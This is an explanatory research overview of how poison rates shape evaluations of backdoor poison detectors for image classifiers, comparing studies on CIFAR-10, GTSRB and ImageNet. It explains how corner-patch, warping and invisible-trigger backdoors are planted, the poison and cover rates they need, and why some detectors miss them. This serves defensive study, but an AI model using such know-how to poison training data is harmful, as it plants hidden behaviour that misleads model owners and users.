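# Poison rates in the evaluation of backdoor poison detectors

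## What is a poison rate, and what is a poison detector asked to do?

In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker alters a small share of a machine-learning model's training examples. The trained model then behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's chosen output on any input that carries a certain mark. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed this with a classifier for US street signs, which classified stop signs as speed limits when they had a special sticker on them. Poison detectors are programs that search the training data for the altered examples, so that whoever trains the model can remove them before training. How well detectors work depends a good deal on how many altered examples there are, which is usually measured by the poison rate.

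### An attack with a corner patch

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a public set of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. It has 50,000 training images, with 5,000 in each of ten classes (such as airplanes, birds and trucks), and 10,000 test images.

Say an attacker wants models trained on CIFAR-10 to answer "bird" on command. She takes 150 images of other things, pastes a 3×3 black-and-white pattern into one corner of each, changes their labels to "bird" and puts them back. The pattern is the trigger, the change to an input that makes the model give the attacker's output. "Bird" is the target class, the label that the model is to give to anything with the trigger on it. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the pasting step with a mask m, which is 1 where the patch sits and 0 everywhere else:

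poison pixel (i, j) = v(i, j) if m(i, j) = 1, and x(i, j) if m(i, j) = 0

Here x is the original image and v the pattern. Nine pixels out of 1,024 change.

A truck labeled "bird" doesn't look like a bird, and the patch is the only feature it reliably shares with the other 149 images. The model can therefore easily get all of them right by learning that the patch means "bird", and it applies the same rule to new pictures. Instead of adding a patch, attackers can also blend a faint picture over the whole image or warp the image slightly, so that a person sees nothing odd.

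The attack on the trucks is a dirty-label attack, which adds the trigger to samples of other classes and relabels them as the target class. Anyone who looks at the poison samples sees trucks labelled as birds. A clean-label attack alters only samples that are already in the target class and leaves their labels correct. These samples pass inspection, but the trigger is harder to plant. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) point out in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that learning the patch does little to help a model that can already recognise the bird. They distorted the birds a little before adding the trigger, so that the patch was easier to learn than the bird.

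Some attacks also use cover samples, which are training samples that carry the trigger, or a variant of it, but keep their correct labels. An example is an image of a truck with the patch that is still labeled "truck". Cover samples weaken the link between the trigger and the target class, which makes the poison harder to tell apart from clean data.

### When an attack counts as working

An attack has to meet two conditions. The model's accuracy on clean test images must stay close to that of a model trained on clean data, because otherwise its owner will notice that something is wrong. And the trigger must work on most inputs. The measure for the trigger is the attack success rate, or ASR:

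ASR = (triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class) ÷ (all triggered test inputs from other classes)

Turner and colleagues count only images "from other classes" because a bird with a patch that is classified as "bird" does not show that the trigger worked. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) includes such images and remarks that the difference is small, especially when the ASR is close to 100%. The difference matters more when the ASR is low. With ten equal classes, a model that ignores the trigger and recognises nearly all birds would have an ASR of about 10% by the *DeBackdoor* formula and close to zero by the one above. It is therefore useful to check which formula a paper uses when poison rates are low and attacks begin to fail.

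There is no agreed threshold for a high ASR. Popovic and colleagues say that most attacks require more than 95%, while Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, leave the threshold as a parameter. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the patch attack reached an ASR of 100% on a standard ResNet18 network with a poison rate of 0.3% (150 images). The network's clean accuracy was 93.8%, against 94.1% without poison. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports similarly high ASRs on two simpler sets of small greyscale images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with values between 97% and 100% in every backdoor condition. The largest loss of clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 3.3 percentage points, for a linear model at a 20% poison rate. An ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal such an attack.

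### Three jobs that all go by the name of detection

Researchers use the word "detection" for three different jobs.

One is to find the poison samples in a training set. The defender has the whole dataset, may train as many models on it as she likes, and wants a verdict on each sample. Most methods of this kind train a model on the suspect data, let the backdoor form, and then look inside the model for some sign that sets the poison apart from the clean samples. Two rates describe the result:

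TPR = (poison samples that the detector flags) ÷ (all poison samples)

FPR = (clean samples that the detector flags) ÷ (all clean samples)

Qi and colleagues' own detector, confusion training, feeds a model deliberately mislabelled clean images until the model can fit little except the poison. For the corner patch, they report a true positive rate (TPR) of 100% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1.0%, which means the detector removes all 150 poison images and about 500 of the 49,850 clean ones. A detector with a TPR of 90% would leave behind 15 poison images, called the residual poison.

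Another job is to flag triggered inputs at run time. The model is already in service, perhaps behind a web interface, and the training set may no longer be available. The defender must decide for each incoming input whether to trust the model's answer. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) addresses this task. So does STRIP, an older method, which perturbs an input and flags it if the model's prediction hardly changes.

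The remaining job is to decide whether a finished model has a backdoor, which means giving one verdict per model rather than one per sample. Popovic and colleagues consider a developer who has a model from a stranger, a handful of clean samples and no access to the training data. Their program starts from a random trigger and keeps modifying it to search for one with a high ASR. If it finds one, the developer treats the model as backdoored.

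Papers do not name these jobs consistently. In *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark from 2022, Wu, Chen and colleagues clearly separate "poison detection" (of samples) from "backdoor detection" (of models). But Guo and colleagues reserve "data level" for defences that check inputs at run time, whereas *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) uses "data-level" for filtering both training data and run-time inputs.

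The main subject here is finding poison samples in a training set. Results from the other two jobs are still useful, but they need to be labelled by job because the same percentage counts different things in each. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tests against a label-consistent attack at a 10% poison rate and gives detection rates of 78% for an existing method and 100% for an improved one. Those are percentages of models, and the improved method does not look for poison images. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) is even easier to misread because it uses the vocabulary of training-set detection, reporting a TPR of 0.97 at a poison rate of 1%. Its defence works at run time, and the 0.97 refers to triggered inputs.

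Qi and colleagues also adapted two run-time methods, STRIP and SentiNet, to scan training sets, and compared them with detectors built for that purpose. A poor score for STRIP in that comparison is evidence about the adapted version, but only weak evidence of how well STRIP works at run time.

### Rate, share and count

The poison rate is the number of poison samples divided by the size of the whole training set. Guo et al. and Qi et al. both define it this way. Papers also give the amount of poison as the number of poison samples, or as the within-class poison share, which is the fraction of samples labelled as the target class that are poison.

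In the patch attack, a rate of 0.3% of 50,000 images gives 150 poison images. The attacker takes these from other classes and labels them as birds, so the bird class grows from 5,000 images to 5,150. The within-class share is 150/5,150, or 2.9%. A clean-label attacker would instead alter 150 images already in the bird class, so the class would stay at 5,000 and the share would be 3.0%.

For C classes of equal size and a poison rate r, the within-class share is rC/(1 + rC) for a dirty-label attack that draws on other classes, and simply rC for a clean-label attack. On CIFAR-10, C is 10:

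| Poison rate | Poison images | Share of target class, dirty-label | Share of target class, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.3% | 150 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 500 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50% | 100% |

At low rates the two shares are nearly the same. At 10%, the dirty-label attacker's poison makes up half of the target class, while the clean-label attacker has poisoned the whole class and cannot raise the rate further.

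The number of classes affects the within-class share more than the kind of attack does. Qi and colleagues also poisoned ImageNet, which has 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, at a rate of 1%. This put 13,000 poison images in a class that had about 1,300 images. If they all come from other classes, the within-class share is about 91%, ten times the share for CIFAR-10 in the 1% row of the table. Many detectors examine one class at a time, so their task can differ greatly between two datasets with the same poison rate.

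Papers do not always state the denominator of the poison rate, and a few change it partway through. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) redefines the poisoning rate for clean-label attacks as the share of target-class samples that are poisoned, and sets it to 0.5 for the two clean-label attacks in its main comparison. With ten equal classes, that would be 5% of the training set. Turner and colleagues mention "25% poisoning" for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. This can only be a share of the target class, since the whole class is a tenth of the data. It equals 1,250 images, or a poison rate of 2.5%.

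The poison rate does not include cover samples, which carry a trigger but have correct labels. For the warping attack WaNet on CIFAR-10, Qi and colleagues list a poison rate of 5% and a cover rate of 10%, or 2,500 poison images and 5,000 cover images. The attacker has therefore tampered with 7,500 images, three times the number included in the poison rate.

### Why too little poison leaves no backdoor

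With very little poison, it is easy to keep clean accuracy normal, because almost all the training data is clean, but hard to get a high ASR. Training adjusts the model to reduce its total error over all samples, and each poison sample is only one term in that sum. Qi and colleagues trained in batches of 128 images. With 150 poison images among 50,000, about one batch in three contains any poison. With five, about one batch in 78 does, so almost every update trains the model only on the clean task. A large network can also memorise five odd images individually without learning a rule about the patch that applies to new images. *CIS-BA* (2025), which attacks object detectors, attributes the failure at low rates to "insufficient exposure during training". Its ASR rose with the poison rate until the rate reached about 0.9%, then levelled off.

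There is no single rate at which this happens. Guo and colleagues describe a 2017 attack on a face-recognition model that used a pair of glasses as the trigger and exceeded 90% ASR at a poison rate of about 0.01%. In the 2026 experiments on run-time defence for vision-language models, a rate ten times as high, 0.1%, gave an ASR of zero for all three triggers. These results don't conflict, because the tasks and models are so different. The subtlety of the trigger also matters. Qi and colleagues did not lower WaNet's poison rate below 2% because the attack stopped working.

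Whether an attack succeeds at a given poison rate also depends on the network. Wu and colleagues found that, without a defence, ASR mostly rose with the poison rate between 0.1% and 10%. Yet at 5% on CIFAR-10, several attacks, including the plain corner patch, failed to implant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3, although PreAct-ResNet18 was easy to backdoor. Part of the reason may be that EfficientNet-B3 had not learned the clean task well, reaching only 65% accuracy under their basic training scheme. The minimum effective rate, which is the lowest poison rate at which an attack reaches a stated ASR, can therefore be interpreted only alongside the training setup used to measure it.

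## Which poison rates do published evaluations use, and why?

Researchers choose poison rates for evaluations in three ways. A fixed-rate design gives every attack the same rate. A minimum-rate design gives each attack the lowest rate at which it still works well. A sweep runs each attack at a series of rates, for example from 0.1% to 10%. Many papers use a single rate per attack in the main results and a sweep in an appendix.

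*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, and recorded the poison rates in each. The most common rates were 1% and 5%. About 5% of the papers used 0.5%, and 10% used a rate as high as 20%. Nearly 60% of the defences work on a finished model, so these figures describe research on backdoor defences in general, not just poison detectors.

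### One rate for every attack

Using a fixed poison rate saves computing time. The 2024 version of BackdoorBench has 12 attacks, 16 defences, four datasets and four networks, so each additional poison rate adds 3,072 combinations. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing time for their 2,798 successful runs.

Even researchers who favour other designs use a fixed rate when experiments require a lot of computation. Qi and colleagues used 1% for all three of their attacks on ImageNet and for two attacks on Ember, a set of 600,000 feature vectors from Windows programs. Wu and colleagues ran BackdoorBench at five rates, but their overview of the results covers only the 5% rate.

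A fixed rate also makes attacks easier to compare, since a difference in the results cannot come from the amount of poison. But the attacks may then differ greatly in strength. On CIFAR-10, the corner patch already reaches an ASR of 100% at a poison rate of 0.3%, so 5% is far more than necessary. The warping attack WaNet reaches 93.9% at 5% and stops working at much lower rates, so no single rate is close to the minimum for both attacks.

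Recent papers use different poison rates. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a detector for training sets in which some classes are much larger than others. They poison unbalanced versions of MNIST at 0.3% and 0.4%. The table compares these rates with those in other work from 2025 and 2026.

| Work | Year | Task | Poison rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues | 2025 | Compare 15 defences of several kinds | 0, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% |
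| *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* | 2025 | Decide whether a model has a backdoor | 10% for a label-consistent attack |
| Lin and colleagues | 2026 | Find poison samples in a training set | 0.3% and 0.4% in tests of class imbalance |
| *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* | 2026 | Stop triggered inputs at run time | 1%, and 0.1%, where the attacks failed |
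| *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* | 2026 | Remove the effect of a backdoor | Half of the target class for clean-label attacks (5% with ten equal classes) |

### The lowest rate that still works

Qi and colleagues say that in their main experiments in 2022 they tried to use the lowest poison rate for each attack that kept its ASR high. They give two reasons. Low rates are more realistic, because attackers prefer to use less poison to avoid being noticed. Attacks with low rates are also harder to defend against, which makes them a more difficult test for a detector.

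The table gives their rates on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of about 39,200 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. It also gives each attack's ASR on an undefended ResNet18, averaged over three runs. Rates in brackets are for cover samples.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 rate | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB rate | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (corner patch) | 0.3% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Blend (faint picture over the image) | 0.3% | 93.5% | 1% | 98.2% |
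| Trojan (visible trigger) | 0.3% | 99.9% | 1% | 100% |
| CL (clean-label, distorted images) | 0.3% | 99.8% | not run | not run |
| SIG (clean-label, faint signal over the image) | 2% | 80.2% | 2% | 52.9% |
| Dynamic (different trigger for each image) | 0.3% | 99.3% | 0.3% | 100% |
| ISSBA (invisible, different for each image) | 2% | 100% | not run | not run |
| WaNet (warping) | 5% (10%) | 93.9% | 5% (10%) | 70.0% |
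| TaCT (works on one source class) | 0.3% (0.3%) | 99.6% | 0.5% (0.5%) | 99.8% |
| Adap-Patch (built to evade detectors) | 0.3% (0.3%) | 100% | 0.3% (0.3%) | 53.4% |
| Adap-Blend (built to evade detectors) | 0.3% (0.6%) | 84.8% | 0.5% (1%) | 93.9% |

Seven of the 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and five of the nine on GTSRB meet the 95% threshold that Popovic and colleagues describe. If the threshold were 80%, every attack would pass on CIFAR-10, but SIG, Adap-Patch and WaNet would still fail on GTSRB, where SIG and Adap-Patch succeed on only about half of the triggered images.

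These three attacks (SIG, Adap-Patch and WaNet) have the same rate on GTSRB as on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues raised the rate on GTSRB for BadNet, Blend, Trojan, TaCT and Adap-Blend, and the ASR for those attacks is at least 93.9%. They therefore appear to have carried some rates over from CIFAR-10 without searching again. SIG may have had little room for an increase because a clean-label attack poisons only images from the target class. Its 2% rate is about 784 images, and an average GTSRB class has 912. Adap-Patch and WaNet did not have this limit.

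A working attack must also keep accuracy on clean images normal, and WaNet on GTSRB falls short on this condition too. The poisoned models averaged 92.9% clean accuracy over the three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, compared with 97.0% for models trained without poison.

The rates are also not always the lowest possible. Qi and colleagues use 2% for ISSBA and 5% for WaNet in their main experiments, but in a separate sweep they ran ISSBA down to 1% and WaNet down to 2% and treated both attacks as still effective. The main rates are better described as low enough to make detection difficult and high enough for the attacks to work on CIFAR-10.

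A true minimum would also be hard to establish because it can vary between runs. Wu and colleagues report that ASR fluctuates widely when they repeat an attack with a different random choice of images to poison. They tested four ways of choosing the images, using four attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The method made little difference at a poison rate of 10% but mattered at 1%. An attack that passes the threshold with one set of 150 images might miss it with another, so finding the minimum takes several runs at each candidate rate.

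### When attacks have different rates

When each attack has its own poison rate, it is hard to tell what causes a difference in detection scores. Qi and colleagues' results for spectral signatures, a detector from 2018, show how large this problem can be. Within each class, the detector removes the images whose features inside the trained network stand out most along the main direction of variation. Qi and colleagues set the number of images to remove from each class at 1.5 times the number of poison images in the whole dataset, up to half of the class.

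At a poison rate of 0.3% on CIFAR-10, the detector removes 225 images from each of ten classes, or 2,250 in total. At most 150 of them can be poison, so the FPR must be between 4.2% and 4.5% whatever the attack, and the measured values for all eight attacks at this rate are in that range. The FPR is 28.6% for SIG and 28.7% for ISSBA, both at a 2% poison rate, and 48.0% for WaNet at 5%. These differences follow almost entirely from the poison rate, so WaNet's higher FPR is not evidence that warped images are harder for the detector to handle.

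The TPRs are not comparable either, because the detector removed a different number of images for each attack. Spectral signatures caught 87.2% of WaNet's poison but only 18.0% of Trojan's. For WaNet, the detector removed about half of the dataset, and removing half at random would catch about 50% of the poison. For Trojan, it removed 2,250 images, and removing that many at random would catch 4.5%. Both results are better than chance, but they do not show that warping is easier to detect than the Trojan trigger.

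Comparisons between attacks with equal rates do not have this problem. Activation clustering splits the images of each class into two groups by their internal features and flags a group if it is small enough. It found 100% of the BadNet poison and none of the Trojan poison, both at a poison rate of 0.3%, so the difference must come from the attacks. The same detector found 94.8% of WaNet's poison, but WaNet has nearly 17 times as many poison images as Trojan, so its higher detection rate could come from the extra poison, the trigger, or both.

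Using the true poison rate to set the detector also gives it an advantage, since a real defender would not know that rate. On CIFAR-10 with no poison, spectral signatures removed 15.0% of the images, more than three times as many as at a poison rate of 0.3%. The formula would give the same percentage for an assumed rate of 1%.

### Sweeping a range of rates

A sweep can separate the two effects, because it changes the rate while the attack stays the same. Three large evaluations used the following values:

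| Evaluation | Datasets in the sweep | Poison rates |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Wu and colleagues (2022 and 2024) | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Abad and colleagues (2025) | MNIST, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | 0, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% |

The three have 0.5%, 1% and 5% in common. Qi and colleagues compared confusion training with two other detectors, SPECTRE and SCAn, over this range, but they ran all 11 attacks at only one of the six rates, 5%. They stopped the clean-label attacks there, short of poisoning the whole target class, and left out the lowest rates for ISSBA and WaNet. At 5%, the clean-label attacks poison half of the target class, and the corner patch attack uses more than 16 times as much poison as in the main experiments.

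#### Are low rates harder to defend against?

Qi and colleagues argue for low rates on the assumption that low rates are the harder case. Results from BackdoorBench partly contradict this. Wu and colleagues concluded in 2022 that more poison does not always make an attack stronger once the victim uses a defence, and can make it easier to stop. They reached the same conclusion in the 2024 version, which included more attacks and defences. The effect of the poison rate depended on the kind of defence.

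With defences that filter the training set, such as activation clustering and spectral signatures, the remaining ASR mostly rose with the poison rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that these defences miss more poison samples when there are more to find. This can happen even if the TPR stays constant. At a TPR of 90%, a poison rate of 10% leaves 500 poison images in the training set, more than three times the 150 that gave the corner patch an ASR of 100%. A rate of 0.3% leaves only 15, which may be too few for a backdoor, so the higher rate would be more dangerous for the owner of the final model.

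Whether low poison rates are harder therefore depends on the measure. Qi and colleagues focused mainly on separating poison from clean samples, which many detectors do poorly when there is little poison. BackdoorBench scores the model after the defence, so its score includes the effect of any remaining poison.

With defences that fine-tune a trained model on a small set of clean images, the attack success rate first rose with the poison rate and then dropped sharply. Wu and colleagues studied this pattern using CL on CIFAR-10. They suggest that at a 5% poison rate the model still fits clean images so well that fine-tuning hardly changes it, but that at 10% it fits them less well. Before the defence, the model's accuracy on the fine-tuning images was 99% at the 5% poison rate and 92% at the 10% rate.

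They report a similar contrast for anti-backdoor learning, a defence that isolates the samples the model learns fastest and then makes the model unlearn them. None of the 500 images it isolated were poison at a 5% poison rate, while all 500 were poison at 10%.

These examples may reflect the use of clean-label attacks more than the effect of high poison rates. At a rate of 10%, CL would poison the entire target class. The model would then train on no ordinary images of that class, which alone could lower its accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Wu and colleagues' example for a third defence, which removes suspicious neurons, also uses a clean-label attack, SIG, and compares rates of 5% and 10%. A dirty-label attack at 10% leaves all the clean images of the target class in place, so the explanation may not apply to it.

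#### The 2025 evaluation

Abad and colleagues chose poison rates of 1% and 5% because they are the most common in the literature. They added 0.5% to represent a subtle attack, 20% to represent an obvious one, and 0% to measure what a defence does when there is no attack. They ran 15 defences against five attacks on four kinds of network, using each defence's default settings.

Testing at a poison rate of zero is useful because it can show whether a defence damages the model by itself. On CIFAR-100, the defence AIBD reduced clean accuracy to 3.6% with no poison in the data. Its low ASR at the other rates is therefore not evidence that it defends well, since the model has stopped working.

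The results for CIFAR-100 broadly agree with those from BackdoorBench. As the poison rate rose from 0.5% to 20%, the average ASR after the defence rose from 41.4% to 95.3% with spectral signatures, and from 8.3% to 68.3% with Metasift, which looks for a clean subset of the data before training. But it fell from 32.0% to 25.0% with neural attention distillation, which repairs a trained model by fine-tuning. Abad and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as the poison rate rises, which fits the data-filtering defences better than the others.

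However, the averages at different rates do not cover exactly the same attacks. One of the five attacks, Narcissus, is clean-label, and each class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100. Abad and colleagues therefore ran it at three rates instead of five, presumably 0, 0.5% and 1%. The averages for 5% and 20% must therefore exclude it, so part of the change between 1% and 5% could come from the missing attack. Separate curves for each attack would avoid this.

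They also repeated the corner-patch attack ten times on CIFAR-100 at a poison rate of 0.5%. The ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy was stable for most. Differences of a few points between single runs at low rates therefore mean little.

Abad and colleagues criticise the field for choosing poison rates arbitrarily and without a common benchmark, which they think favours the defences. In their guidelines, they recommend using varied datasets, networks and attacks, tuning all compared methods equally, repeating runs, testing against attackers who know the defence, and reporting running times and results without an attack. They also call for a public list of baselines, but they do not recommend any poison rates.

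### What could a real attacker achieve?

None of these evaluations bases its rates on an estimate of how much data an attacker could poison. Qi and colleagues call low rates realistic because attackers want to stay hidden, but in their threat model an attacker can alter up to half of the training set. Abad and colleagues took their two central rates from earlier papers.

The plausible poison rate depends on how the attacker gains access to the training data. Abad and colleagues mention developers who train on public datasets from untrusted sources. Whoever uploads such a dataset controls all of it, so a rate of 10% or even 20% is possible. The attacker is then limited mainly by the risk that someone notices and by the loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

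They also describe attackers with much less access, who submit malicious inputs through a public interface or put stickers on stop signs and hope that the results end up in someone's training data. Such an attacker can supply a limited number of samples, which may be hard to increase, and the resulting poison rate depends on the size of the dataset. Five hundred images are 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet (100,000 training images), but only about 0.04% of ImageNet. A rate of 20% on ImageNet would take about 260,000 images. An outside contributor is unlikely to supply that many, so tests at 20% are mostly relevant to attackers who control the source of the data.

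Class balance also affects the poison budget. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 have classes of equal size, but Lin and colleagues point out that healthy samples in medical datasets can outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to one. They made unbalanced versions of MNIST, put the corner patch on images from small classes and relabelled them as the largest class. One of their experiments used only 18 poison images. The ASR rose with the imbalance when the number of poison images was constant, and they report that unbalanced data were also more vulnerable at a constant poison rate.

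Detection also became harder. The TPR of activation clustering fell from 61.8% when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest to 0.1% when it was 200 times as large. An evaluation on balanced data may therefore overstate both how much poison an attacker needs and how much of it a detector would find.

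## At what poison rate do warping and invisible-trigger attacks stop working?

Qi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the warping attack WaNet stops working below a poison rate of 2% (1,000 images), and the invisible-trigger attack ISSBA below 1% (500 images), whereas they ran the corner patch with as few as 50 images. Other researchers' results differ a good deal, and in one study WaNet was still unreliable at 2%.

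### How the two triggers differ from a patch

A corner patch puts the same nine pixel values in the same place in every poison image. WaNet moves the existing pixels instead. Abad and colleagues outline the method in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification* (2023), a separate and earlier study from their 2025 survey. The attacker draws a small grid of random shifts, enlarges it to the size of the image so that neighbouring pixels move in nearly the same direction, and limits how far any pixel can move. The result is a field M, which gives a small shift for each position p:

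poison image at p = x(p + M(p))

Here x is the original image. The field is the same for all poison images, but the change in pixel values is not. For small shifts, it is roughly the shift multiplied by the local gradient of the image, which measures how quickly the brightness changes around that point:

x(p + M(p)) − x(p) ≈ M(p) · ∇x(p)

The warp changes almost nothing in a patch of clear sky, where the gradient is near zero. The change is larger at the edge of a wing, and its sign depends on whether the wing is lighter or darker than the sky. The poison images therefore share no fixed pattern of pixel values, which is why Qi and colleagues count WaNet among the attacks with sample-specific triggers.

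WaNet also uses cover samples, which carry the warp plus random noise, so that the model has to tell the attacker's warp from similar ones. Otherwise, the model could learn that any distorted image belongs to the target class, and many accidental distortions would then set off the backdoor. Abad and colleagues describe the original recipe as 10% poison and 20% cover samples. Qi and colleagues halved both in their main experiments.

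ISSBA, which some papers call SSBA, makes its trigger with a neural network called an encoder. The encoder takes an image and a string of text chosen by the attacker, and hides the string in faint changes spread over the whole image. These changes differ from image to image because the encoder adapts them to the content, but the poison images all share the hidden string and the encoder's way of writing it.

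### Why a faint or varying trigger needs more examples

A simple statistical model gives the general idea. Suppose the trigger raises some measurable feature of an image by an amount μ, and the same feature varies between ordinary images with a standard deviation σ. Averaged over n poison images, the random variation shrinks to σ/√n. The trigger stands out once μ is several times larger than that, so the number of images needed grows as

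n ∝ (σ/μ)²

Halving the strength of the trigger quadruples the number of poisoned examples needed to learn it. A high-contrast patch has a large μ (trigger strength) and a small σ (natural variation), since few natural photographs have a black-and-white grid in the corner. A warp has almost no average effect on any single pixel, because its effects at different edges cancel out, so the model must first form a more complicated feature that responds to the warp.

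Neural networks do more than average one fixed feature, so the formula can't predict a minimum rate for a real attack. But experiments with patches support the general point. Abad and colleagues (2023) varied the size and colour of a square patch while keeping the poison rate constant. At a rate of 1%, enlarging the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width and height raised the ASR of a ResNet-152 network from 40% to more than 90%. On CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.5% (250 poison images), GoogLeNet had an ASR of about 10% with a small black patch in the top right corner and almost 90% with a white patch of the same size in the bottom left.

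The researchers concluded that patch size mattered more than the poison rate over the range they tested, from 0.5% to 2%. A minimum rate therefore applies only to one version of a trigger. A stronger warp would probably require fewer poisoned images, but the distortion would be easier to see.

### The measured success rates

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested *IBD-PSC*, their method for detecting triggered inputs at run time, on ResNet18 networks backdoored with each attack. They used a poison rate of 10% in their main experiments. For WaNet and the corner patch on CIFAR-10, they also tested rates from 2% to 10%, making sure that the ASR stayed above 80%.

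The table lists their results beside those of the other two studies. The 2023 figures from Abad and colleagues are the highest ASRs they report for each attack across four kinds of network and two datasets.

| Study | Dataset | Poison rate | WaNet ASR | ISSBA ASR | Corner or other patch ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abad and colleagues (2023) | CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | up to 12% | up to 50% | varies with the patch |
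| Abad and colleagues (2023) | CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet | 2% | up to 59% | up to 90% | 99% |
| Hou and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2% | over 80% | not given | over 80% |
| Qi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2% | not given | 100% | not given |
| Qi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5% | 93.9% | not given | not given |
| Qi and colleagues | GTSRB | 5% | 70.0% | not run | not given |
| Hou and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
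| Hou and colleagues | GTSRB | 10% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Hou and colleagues | ImageNet subset | 10% | 96.7% | 99.0% | 99.8% |

ISSBA had a higher ASR than WaNet in every study that tested both at the same poison rate. Part of the reason may be that an encoder can be trained to hide a string in a form that another network can read, whereas a random warp is not designed to be readable. WaNet's cover samples also lower its ASR.

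WaNet's ASR of 12% at a poison rate of 0.5% may mean that there was no backdoor. Abad and colleagues count images of the target class in the ASR, so a clean CIFAR-10 model would score about 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a clean model would score only about 0.5%.

An attacker could respond by using more poison, but this can lower the model's accuracy on clean images. At a 10% rate on the ImageNet subset, Hou and colleagues' WaNet model had a clean accuracy of 76.8%, compared with 80.8% for the patch model and 80.3% for the ISSBA model. On CIFAR-10, however, the WaNet model was the most accurate of the three.

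The papers that introduced these attacks did not focus on low rates. The WaNet recipe starts at 10% poison, and Abad and colleagues' survey of earlier experiments lists rates of 2% to 10% for ISSBA. Abad and colleagues conclude from their own results that such triggers may be impractical for attackers with little data, at least when the victim adapts a pretrained network. Even at Qi and colleagues' more favourable minimum rate for WaNet, an attacker would need 26,000 poison images in the full ImageNet training set, if the rate carried over.

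### Why the minimum differs between studies

At a poison rate of 2%, WaNet had an ASR of more than 80% in one study and at most 59% in another. The two setups probably differ most in training. Hou and colleagues trained whole networks for 200 passes over the data, and so did Qi and colleagues on CIFAR-10. In the 2023 study, Abad and colleagues used transfer learning, adapting networks already trained on ImageNet to a new task. For three of the four networks, they froze everything except the last layer and the normalisation layers, and they trained for only 20 passes.

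With 1,000 poison images, 200 passes show the model a poison image 200,000 times, compared with 20,000 times for 20 passes. The frozen layers also make the backdoor harder to learn. The last layer can only combine features that the earlier layers already compute, and features learned for recognising objects probably respond only weakly to a slight warp. In an extreme case, Abad and colleagues trained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older network, and even the patch attack had an ASR of nearly 0%. The network began to learn the backdoor once they unfroze all of its final, fully connected layers. They conclude that backdoors are easier to plant when the victim trains from scratch, and they recommend that anyone who proposes a stronger trigger also test it with transfer learning.

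#### Who controls the training?

Qi and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies poisoned data but has no influence over training. Hou and colleagues classify WaNet as a training-controlled attack, in which the attacker can also change the training procedure.

A poison rate can mean something different when the attacker runs the training. Such an attacker could warp a new random 10% of the images in every pass. After 20 passes, about 88% of all images would have appeared with the warp at least once. In a fixed poisoned dataset, the same 10% would appear with the warp every time. Both attacks have a nominal rate of 10%, but the first warps far more distinct images, which should help the model learn the warp rather than the individual images. A minimum rate measured with the attacker running the training would therefore probably be too low for an attacker who can only contribute data.

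#### Cover samples

Changing the poison rate can also change the number of cover samples per poison sample. Qi and colleagues say that they varied one factor at a time in their sweeps and kept the rest as in the main experiments. If that includes WaNet's cover rate of 10%, there were two cover samples for each poison sample at a poison rate of 5%, five at 2%, and there would be ten at 1%. The attack may then have failed below 2% partly because correctly labeled images made up a growing majority of the distorted ones. An attacker who reduced both rates together might succeed at lower poison rates, though with a less precise trigger.

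#### Datasets and image sizes

WaNet's ASR on GTSRB was only 70.0% at a poison rate of 5% in Qi and colleagues' experiments, but 99.7% at 10% in Hou and colleagues'. The low ASR at 5% may partly reflect models that had not been trained well. Qi and colleagues trained for 100 passes on this dataset, and their poisoned models had a clean accuracy of 92.9%, while Hou and colleagues trained for 200 passes and theirs had 99.4%. The minimum poison rate for traffic signs may therefore not lie between 5% and 10%.

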